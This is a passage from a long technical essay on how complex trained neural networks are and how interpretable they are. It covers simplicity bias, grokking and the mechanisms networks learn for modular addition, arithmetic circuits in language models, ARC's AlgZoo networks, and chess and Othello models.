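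All this concerns readable explanations. Like the sine-wave network, a trained array still has a short description in its training program and random seed. Another of Wolfram's examples shows that a shorter solution may even be harder to read. The function behind rule 30 can be written with AND and XOR, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1:

new cell = left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right)

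Wolfram turned this formula for rule 30 into a rule array piece by piece. The result was easy to follow, but it was considerably larger than the smallest array for the same function, which looks random, and larger than the arrays that mutation found. In the 50-step task, by contrast, the shortest solution is also the clearest.

### What complicated pictures can prove

Wolfram infers irreducibility mainly from how complicated the pictures of these systems look. Appearance is a poor guide even for rule 146, which looks random but reduces to the trivial rule 128. Israeli and Goldenfeld found this reduction, and in a longer account of the work, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost all automata have a coarse description at a large enough scale. That supports Wolfram's belief in pockets of reducibility, although a pocket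 may contain nothing of interest, as when rule 110 reduces to rule 0.

Calling the trained arrays irreducible is also a problem because anyone who knows the step function can write down the array's answer to a training input without running the array. Other inputs may have no such shortcut. When Wolfram started the array from rows with several 1s, the most common result was an empty row, and the next most common were the function's two values, 0 and 1. There seemed to be no simple way to say which rows led to which result. So a system may be easy to predict on the task it learned, even if nobody can explain how its parts produce the answer.

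The outcome also depends on the kind of search. As an alternative to random mutation, Wolfram tested every possible single change and made the best one, which is closer to gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. On a 30-step survival task with arrays of AND and XOR, this search found a slow but "mechanical" route to a solution when it started from a uniform array. On the step function, it got stuck from almost any starting point. Wolfram also trained an ordinary network of about 100 parameters by gradient descent, and its internal values looked very complicated too. But failing to interpret a picture of those values is weak evidence that no interpretation exists, and researchers have found a clear mechanism in a small network that learned modular addition by gradient descent.

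### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared a network produced by mutation with one trained by gradient descent, and found that the mutated network was much tidier. Each network produces a single picture by taking a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as input and giving the pixel's colour as output. Every internal neuron therefore also produces a picture, which a person can inspect.

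The tidy network came from Picbreeder, a website whose visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing their favourites from 15 variants. One line of descent produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull, which it did almost perfectly. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth wider or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, no layer before the output is left-right symmetric, and changing a weight distorts the skull in meaningless ways.

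The first network draws the same skull without the mess, so the skull can't have forced the second to be messy. Mutation doesn't always produce messy networks either. But the comparison favours Picbreeder, because the skull originally came from a regular network, so a regular solution was certain to exist. Human visitors also guided the mutations, and the networks started small and grew over many generations. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

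Gradient descent can produce networks with more regular internal patterns if the training score rewards them. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network while a second learned to compress and rebuild its internal activity, and penalised the first when that activity was hard to rebuild. On a picture of a butterfly, the penalised network gave nearly the same output as an ordinary one but had more regular patterns inside. They also trained transformers on division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on the whole numbers from 0 to 96. Transformers usually memorise the training problems long before they can solve new ones. With the most effective version of the penalty, the median run reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth as many training steps.

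This counts against Wolfram's expectation that machine learning would lose its successes if its solutions had to be understandable. A push towards regularity made learning faster, although these tasks are small and a regular network isn't necessarily an understandable one.

### The bias towards simple functions

Wolfram describes training as sampling from the typical complexity of simple programs. For neural networks, there is good evidence that the samples are far from typical. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, examined what an untrained network with random weights computes. Their network had seven inputs, two layers of 40 neurons each and one output, with every input and output either 0 or 1. Seven such inputs can form 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3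 × 10³⁸. They drew up to 10 billion random sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared.

If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. Instead, some appeared again and again, and a curve fitted to the counts suggests that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. All the common functions were simple. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

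P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network's design but not on f. K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated it by writing the function's 128 outputs as a string and applying a measure based on a standard compression method. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. Under the bound, a function with high probability must be simple, but this doesn't prove that a network has any bias, so the evidence for the bias comes from the counts.

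*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) shows why the strength of the bias toward simplicity matters. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function of 20 bits as one of 100 bits. A learner without the bias would nearly always pick a complex function because most functions are complex.

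To test this, Mingard and colleagues used a 10-layer network whose bias toward simple functions they could weaken by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained it on 64 of the 128 patterns and tested it on the other 64. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training patterns perfectly, and choosing one at random would do no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with the full bias made far fewer errors than networks with the weakened bias. The fully biased networks typically learned a function even simpler than the target, while the others typically learned a more complex one. When the target was very complex, both did badly. The weakened bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

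These experiments concern which function a network computes, while Wolfram's claim concerns how the network computes it. Both can be right, since the two skull networks compute nearly the same function and only one is tidy. But if the function is simple, a short program can replace the network. The network of Valle Pérez and colleagues has about 2,000 parameters, or 32,000 bits at 16 bits each. A table of its 128 outputs takes 128 bits, and a simple function can be described in fewer.

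### From seven inputs to large models

In the *Peer Review File* for the study by Mingard and colleagues, one referee objected that nobody uses such networks, and that the study's title should have mentioned only 10-layer networks with seven Boolean inputs. Two other referees recommended publication. Mingard and colleagues responded to the objection by saying that larger networks behave in much the same way, even in the limit of infinite width. This addresses the size of the network better than the size of the problem, because nobody can list every function on photographs or text. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), weakening the bias again increased the error, but Mingard and colleagues could not repeat the full calculation on systems that large.

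It is also unclear how much the bias in random weights explains what gradient descent finds. Mingard and colleagues report that gradient descent finds roughly the same functions, with similar frequency, as random sampling of weights that fit the training data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, describe two experiments that seem to conflict. In one, with at most 32 training examples, gradient descent generalised better than random weights that fit the data. In the other, with much larger training sets, random weights often did as well or better. Pakman and colleagues tested the range between them, using 30, 300 and 600 images and networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each limited to two values. Gradient descent's advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. That makes the network's design look more important, but large models are trained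 on far more data than 600 images. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training method introduces.

The bias towards simple functions also varies with the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) attributes it largely to activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's total input into its output. Researchers chose these formulas by trial and error, mostly on image tasks. The bias can also be harmful. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a result that transformers favour simple functions so strongly that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets. What counts as simple depends on the measure. *ALTA* (2024) compared transformers' behaviour with that of two programs for the same task, one with 7 rules and one with 31. The transformers behaved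 more like the 31-rule program, which needs fewer layers to run.

*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers trained on natural text first learn patterns that involve few tokens. They then stop improving on those patterns but continue to learn ones that involve more tokens. The bias affects the order of learning, but it doesn't prevent a model from becoming complex as training continues. The Boolean experiments also give reason to expect this, because the bias only selects among functions that fit the data. If no simple function predicts text well, a preference for simple functions won't give a language model a short description.

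## Addition learned alone and addition learned from text

Addition is a simple function that helps to predict text. In text, 95 usually follows "36 + 59 =", so a language model lowers its loss a little by learning to add. Small networks can also learn addition from sums alone. Researchers have reverse-engineered both kinds of network, so we can compare how they perform nearly the same task.

The best-studied small network adds modulo 113. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112, adds them, and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-block transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Adding up the parameters in its layers gives about 227,000.

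### From memorising to adding

The network soon got all of its training sums right and most other sums wrong. This lasted for thousands of epochs, or passes through the training sums. Then, around epoch 10,000, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the network changed gradually inside, even though the jump looks sudden. They first worked out that the finished network relies on a few periodic patterns. They then measured how well the network did at earlier stages of training with only those patterns in its output, and how well it did without them.

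- **Up to about epoch 1,400**, the network memorised the training sums and made no use of the patterns.
- **From about 1,400 to 9,400**, it came to depend on the patterns even for sums it had memorised, but its loss on new sums stayed high.
- **From about 9,400 to 14,000**, the memorised answers faded and the loss on new sums dropped.

The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Weight decay favours the periodic method because it needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of separate answers. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty never switched to the periodic method. When there were enough training sums, the loss on training sums and new sums fell together, with no delay.

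A network can contain a method for addition long before its answers show it. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes simpler networks, without a transformer's attention, trained on sums with many wrong answers mixed in. Some of these networks scored only 0.40%. The researchers used the timing of the waves in their weights to build cleaned-up networks, which got 95.8% of sums right.

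### Adding on a circle

On a dial with 113 marks, numbered from 0, a chosen frequency k places the number n at mark k × n, counting round the dial as many times as necessary. Each full turn subtracts 113. With k = 14, the number 70 lands on mark 76, because 14 × 70 = 980, which is 8 full turns and 76 marks. The number 60 lands on mark 49. Adding the two marks gives 125, which is one full turn and 12 marks. The correct answer to 70 + 60 modulo 113 is 17, which also lands on mark 12, because 14 × 17 = 238, or two full turns and 12 marks.

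The network represents a mark by two coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle. With w = 2πk/113, it can find the coordinates of the sum from two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For k = 14, the coordinates of 70 are (−0.468, −0.884) and those of 60 are (−0.914, 0.405). The first identity gives 0.428 + 0.358 = 0.786, and the second gives 0.808 − 0.189 = 0.619. These are the coordinates of mark 12.

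The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One frequency is not enough to pick out the answer reliably. The number 9, for instance, lands on mark 13, right next to mark 12, and scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies and added up the scores. If all five count equally, some of the totals for 70 + 60 are:

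| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 33 does, so the correct answer wins easily.

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much higher, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. So the part of the output that the five cosines don't account for is not further knowledge about addition.

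### The length of the description

A full table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries of log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits each, or about 87,000 bits. About half of that is enough, because a + b equals b + a. At 16 bits each, the network's parameters take up 3.6 million bits, about forty times as much as the full table.

The description in terms of frequencies is far shorter than either. There are only 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k give mirror images of the same circle. Specifying five of them takes about 22 bits. Recording the strength of each to ten bits would add 50 more, and a short program can encode the trigonometric identities. An ordinary program that adds and takes the remainder is shorter still, since the only number it needs is 113.

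The sums don't determine which frequencies the network uses. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the 113 numbers on 113 different marks, so each works as well as any other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, trained 151 networks on addition modulo 59, another prime, from different random starts. The networks' frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all the possible values. Much of the information in even the short description therefore comes from accidents of training.

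Making a network's file smaller does not make its method easier to understand. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that modular addition networks whose weights could take only two or three values tended to learn frequency-based methods similar to those of ordinary networks, but extra noise made them, if anything, harder to interpret.

### Other ways to do the same sums

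In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method above the Clock and found that other networks add differently. The Clock has to multiply coordinates together, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that sets how much each input contributes. When they fixed the attention so that both numbers always contributed equally, the networks tended to learn another method, the Pizza.

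The Pizza puts the numbers on the same kind of circle but uses the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to tell which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for its neurons to produce. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is a weakness because when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and every answer scores near zero. Networks compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle was enough for 32.8% of sums and three circles were enough for 91.4%.

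Wider networks needed stronger attention before they switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and some networks may have mixed the two. Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles. For networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. The test for a clean circle was strict, so some of the others may have used slightly distorted circles. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain those methods.

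As with the two skull networks, the data can't explain why these networks' mechanisms differ, because they all learned the same function perfectly. It is also unclear why training produces circles at all. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to a finished method in which each frequency contributes to the choice of answer. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that existing theory assumes part of what it should explain, because it describes the weights in terms of frequencies from the start.

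### Explaining the remaining layer

The early accounts described the inputs and outputs of the network's main layer of 512 neurons, but not how the layer computed one from the other. Checking the layer's output for every possible pair of numbers shows that it works, but that check is no shorter than a table of all the answers.

Yip and colleagues filled this gap for Pizza networks. Each neuron in the layer passes on its total input if that is positive and outputs zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. Each neuron also has its own offset angle φ, and in the network they studied most closely the offsets were spread fairly evenly round the circle. If there were infinitely many neurons, their combined contribution to the score of c would be an area under a curve:

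∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

The integral goes once around the circle. The real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the area with rectangles, one per neuron. One formula therefore replaces a long list of neurons.

For the main network, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also wanted to bound this error from the weights without checking every pair, but the best upper bound they could prove was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. The bound is so much weaker because they had no efficient way to show how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

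The account fits some networks better than others. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, but the offsets were roughly even in only 54 of those. Yip and colleagues also found that the main network's scores matched the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, although its neurons were carrying out the Pizza. This happened because most neurons also had a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, which boosts the correct answer exactly where the Pizza fails.

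### Proofs as a test of understanding

Yip and colleagues took the idea of a guarantee from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, but someone who understands how the network works can skip most of the inputs. The length of a proof and the accuracy it guarantees therefore measure how good the explanation behind it is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method applies to any explanation of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it.

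Gross and colleagues tried this on a different task from addition. Their networks received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy whichever number gets the most attention. Across 151 trained networks, the average results were:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
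| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into its separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the account of what each path does | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Understanding the networks made the proofs millions of times shorter, but the shorter proofs guaranteed a lower accuracy, even though the networks were just as accurate. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was better for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

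The obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Each part of the network deviates slightly from the simplified account, with no known pattern. In practice the deviations mostly cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they add up, and it can then guarantee almost nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors stay small.

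The proofs also leave a lot unexplained. Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers someone would still have to read off the network after accepting each explanation. The count was roughly 4,000 to 8,000 for the shorter proofs, and the whole network has only about 8,300 parameters by my count of the layers.

### Addition in models trained on text

Text models learn addition as a small part of a much larger task. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four of these models do arithmetic, focusing on Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They gave it short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and kept only those it answered correctly. To find which components mattered, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and checked whether the answer changed.

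A small set of components preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer, when everything else was held at its average activity. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough for each of the four operations.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active in subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. Each neuron adds only a little to the correct answer's score, but the contributions of many neurons add up to make that score the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern.

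To test the account, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The heuristics also built up gradually during the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

The 96% figure shows that Nikankin and colleagues found where the model does arithmetic, but replacing the neurons with the simple patterns might preserve much less. People also chose the patterns after looking at the neurons, and a neuron counted as a match if its overlap with a pattern was above 60%.

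Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and found something much closer to the Clock. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Nine quantities largely capture how these models represent a number a: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this arrangement a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

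In 36 + 59, the circle with period 2 shows only that the answer is odd. The circle with period 5 gives the remainder after dividing by 5, which is 0, the one with period 10 gives the last digit, 5, and the one with period 100 gives 95. To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted the fitted helix in place of a model's real activity for one of the numbers, a. In GPT-J, this had about 86% of the effect of inserting the real activity. A polynomial in a with as many terms had 37% of the effect.

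They then followed the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention carries the two helices to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. With the other neurons held at their average values, 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, were enough to complete 80% of the problems. When a formula based on the helix replaced the inputs to those neurons, the model kept about 75% of that performance.

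This account is readable but not short. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers for each neuron, or about 124,000 in all, while a table of all 10,000 sums would take only about 76,000 bits. The formula replaces 4,096 input weights per neuron, but the model also uses those weights for every other kind of text. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model combines two helices into one using the same identities as the Clock, but they could not find that step or isolate the multiplication.

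Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a similar split in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable stand-in and traced how it adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the approximate size of the answer, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together the paths give 95. They say their methods gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including ones unrelated to addition.

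These accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 2 responds to even numbers, and someone looking at that neuron alone would call it a heuristic. A neuron that takes its input from the linear part responds to numbers within a range of sizes. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a role but consider them only part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one method among several.

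Work from 2026 tends to support the view that models add using parallel calculations on circles. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module in a language model that computes the sum modulo each circle's period. *The Shape of Addition* studies sums of several numbers, which the model writes out piece by piece, and finds that the model's internal states cluster around ten anchor points, one for each digit.

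### Where the difference comes from

Part of the difference comes from the task. Unlike modular addition on single symbols, ordinary addition in base 10 involves carrying. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer only on ordinary addition of multi-digit numbers. It handled the digits in parallel and used different methods for different positions. That is more complicated than five frequencies, even though the network's training included no text. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, worked out the methods in a similar network for six-digit sums and copied its weights into a larger one, which then used those methods for both addition and subtraction.

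Modular addition is also unusually easy to analyze. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) says that exact analysis would be harder for other modular operations, because not all of them have a known formula of this kind.

The data clearly shape the text models. The models' periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 suit numbers written in base 10, while the frequencies in the modular networks are arbitrary. But this regularity in the data makes the description of the text models shorter, because someone who knows that people write numbers in base 10 can guess the periods.

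GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, or 96 billion bits at 16 bits each, and a table of all two-digit sums would fill less than a millionth of that. Yet it got only 80.5% of those sums right, so a lack of room can't be the reason that text models add imperfectly. Training probably did little to correct GPT-J's mistakes, because sums make up a small part of ordinary text and getting them all right would barely reduce the total loss. The modular network, by contrast, was trained on the same few thousand sums thousands of times, and weight decay had only its method of addition to simplify.

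More training on arithmetic doesn't necessarily produce a general method, however. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-1B, a small text model, after extra arithmetic training. The last digit of each input number was easy to read from the model's internal activity, but the last digit of the sum was almost absent. Improving the internal representation did not stop accuracy from collapsing on numbers with more digits than those in training. Comparing this model with the modular network is not quite fair, because that network has only 113 possible inputs in each position and can't be tested on longer numbers.

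Researchers have also studied the modular networks much more thoroughly than text models. The first two accounts left the networks' main layer unexplained, and only the third showed why a Pizza network's scores looked like those of a Clock. Text models may have simpler mechanisms than the present accounts suggest. To separate the effect of training from that of research effort, researchers would need to train text models on varying amounts of arithmetic and analyse each one as closely as the modular networks, which nobody has yet done.

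### Tiny networks without a full explanation

Effort doesn't always succeed, even on very small networks and simple tasks. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks, as a challenge. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks in the family that ARC has studied longest receive a list of random numbers and have to give the position of the second largest.

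ARC requires a full explanation to predict the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without testing examples. ARC counts, in bits, every surprising fact about the weights that the explanation relied on, and adds whatever is still surprising about the accuracy. The total should be no larger than the number of bits that training used to choose the network, which can't exceed the size of the weights. An explanation that checks every case would fail this test for a larger network, because it would be longer than the network.

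| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full, in about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The network with 432 parameters has 16 internal neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others do the same but exclude a different number, which helps because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. Most of the other eleven neurons are densely connected to one another, and ARC could not match them to a clear role. ARC also could not predict the network's accuracy as well as someone could by testing random examples with the same amount of computation. In the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably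 hard to interpret fully.

Messy data can't be the cause, because the inputs are random numbers and the rule fits in a sentence. The network's small size may be part of the problem. ARC used what it had learned to build a network by hand that works on a clear principle and reaches 99% accuracy, but this design needs 22 internal neurons and therefore 726 parameters. The trained network has only 16 neurons, too few to use the design unchanged.

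## Models that play chess and Othello

Anyone who knows what "second largest" means can find the second largest number in a list at once. The rules of chess are also short, but nobody can work out the best move from them in a reasonable time. Games therefore let researchers separate the complexity of the rules from the complexity of a player who has to move quickly.

### Where AlphaZero's information came from

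DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without training on human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The program plays against itself, using the search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the moves chosen by the search and the results of the games. After many rounds of self-play and training, AlphaZero played better than any human.

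Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in the trained network came from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training procedure is a short program, but the network has tens of millions of parameters.

According to Shannon's theory, it contains almost no information. Processing data with a fixed program can't increase their entropy:

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

If the whole training run is a function of a 64-bit random seed, the weights have at most 64 bits of entropy, however many weights there are.

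Kolmogorov complexity gives a similar answer:

K(weights) ≤ K(rules) + K(training program) + K(seed) + c

Here c is a small constant. Suppose the rules take 400 bytes, the training program 10,000 and the seed 8. Together they take about 83,000 bits, while a model with 20 million parameters at 16 bits each takes 320 million bits. Both bounds assume that someone could repeat the training run exactly.

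Neither measure counts running time. The short program takes thousands of hours on specialised chips to produce the weights, so a player who has to move within minutes can't use it and needs the results of the training in some stored form. Structural information, by contrast, depends on how much running time is allowed. If the limit is long enough to repeat the whole training run, the short program is allowed and the structural information is small. Finzi and colleagues did not measure the structural information in AlphaZero, and the model's parameter count shows only how large the file is.

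### Endgame tables

A short program can also play perfect chess if it has enough time. Let v(s) be the result of position s for the player to move, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If both sides play as well as possible,

v(s) = max over legal moves m of −v(s after m)

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next. The program applies this formula repeatedly until the game ends. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking ten moves ahead (five by each side) requires examining about 6 × 10¹⁴ positions, and most games last much longer.

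For positions with few pieces, chess programmers have computed the results in advance and stored them in endgame tables. *Op1*, an article on the chess website Lichess, explains that the programs work backwards from checkmate. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies these two rules repeatedly until it can mark no more positions as won or lost, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to build the tables for those positions first.

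| Tables | Positions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All positions with 7 pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 18.4 terabytes |
| Some positions with 8 pieces | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 69 terabytes |
| All positions with 8 pieces | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1,500 to 2,000 terabytes (estimate) |

The seven-piece tables took five months to compute, as revoof reports in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, and need only about 0.35 bits per position. The partial eight-piece set covers positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path. These are just 1.3% of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings in real games. The estimate for the full set comes from *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026) by Ronald de Man, who wrote the original Syzygy generator and posts on a programming forum as syzygy. He has now written a generator for eight pieces but does not expect anyone to complete the set by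 2030.

The Kolmogorov complexity of these terabytes of endgame tables is tiny, since the rules and the generator are enough to rebuild them. But a player who needs an answer quickly has to store them, and storing them more compactly can slow lookups. In *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*, Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues found that Syzygy was the most compact of the formats they compared and also had the slowest lookups.

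The size also depends on how much detail the tables record. One of de Man's first eight-piece tables covers six knights and a king against a lone king. The file that records who wins takes up 46 megabytes, because the knights nearly always win. The file that records how long the win takes is 37 times as large. Recording only who wins is coarse-graining again, but here it keeps information that a player would want.

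Trained networks are a compromise between the program and the tables. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine built on the same principles as AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of its network with 109 million parameters, which take up 218 megabytes at 16 bits each. Without any search, the network is rated over 2600 on Lichess, arguably close to grandmaster level. It is more than 80,000 times smaller than the seven-piece tables and handles positions with any number of pieces, but it makes mistakes.

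This undermines part of the messy-world argument. Lillicrap and Kording used Go as their example of knowledge with no compact form, but its rules are as formal as those of chess and contain nothing like the accumulated facts about balloons. If a good Go player has to be complicated, the reason is that working everything out from the rules takes too long. Even so, no one has proved that a fast, strong player must be as large as today's networks. As with rule 54, a network trained on data from short rules can still be large, so a network's size doesn't prove that its data came from a messy source. Photographs may still be messy, but the size of image networks isn't enough to show it.

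### The same games in two orders

The order in which a network reads its data can also change how much it has to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on many human games from Lichess, written out one character at a time. Each example contained a game's moves and its final position, and the two versions of the data differed only in which came first.

For an observer with unlimited time, the order makes no difference:

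H(moves) + H(board | moves) = H(board) + H(moves | board)

The second term on the left is zero because the moves determine the final board. A network that reads the moves first can work out the board by following them, but one that reads the board first has to predict the position without any context and then find moves that lead to it. For instance, a white pawn on e4 must have moved there, but the final position doesn't show when.

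The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters and trained on about 5 billion characters. With the board first, they had more of both random and structural information. With little computation the difference disappeared, probably because the small networks learned only surface statistics that are the same in both versions. Since the games were identical, neither the rules of chess nor the habits of human players can explain the difference.

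Finzi and colleagues expected the harder order to force a network to develop a richer representation of the board. They tested whether the extra structure was useful, but did not look for such a representation inside the networks. They further trained a 10-million-parameter network of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was much more accurate at sorting positions into nine classes, from clearly lost to clearly won.

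The layout of the tasks may explain some of this. Each example in the second task began with a board, which the board-first network had seen at the start of every game and the moves-first network only at the end. However, the puzzles were sequences of moves, which should have favoured the moves-first network, and it did no better. This makes layout less convincing as the whole explanation, but settling the matter would require testing both tasks in both layouts.

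### The board inside an Othello network

Othello shows more clearly what a network learns from moves alone. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines games of this kind using only a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for updating the board.

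In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Most later studies use the version trained on games in which every move was a random choice among the legal ones. Strategy doesn't help predict random moves, so the network has only the rules to learn. This version has 25 million parameters. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that it predicts a legal move in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%.

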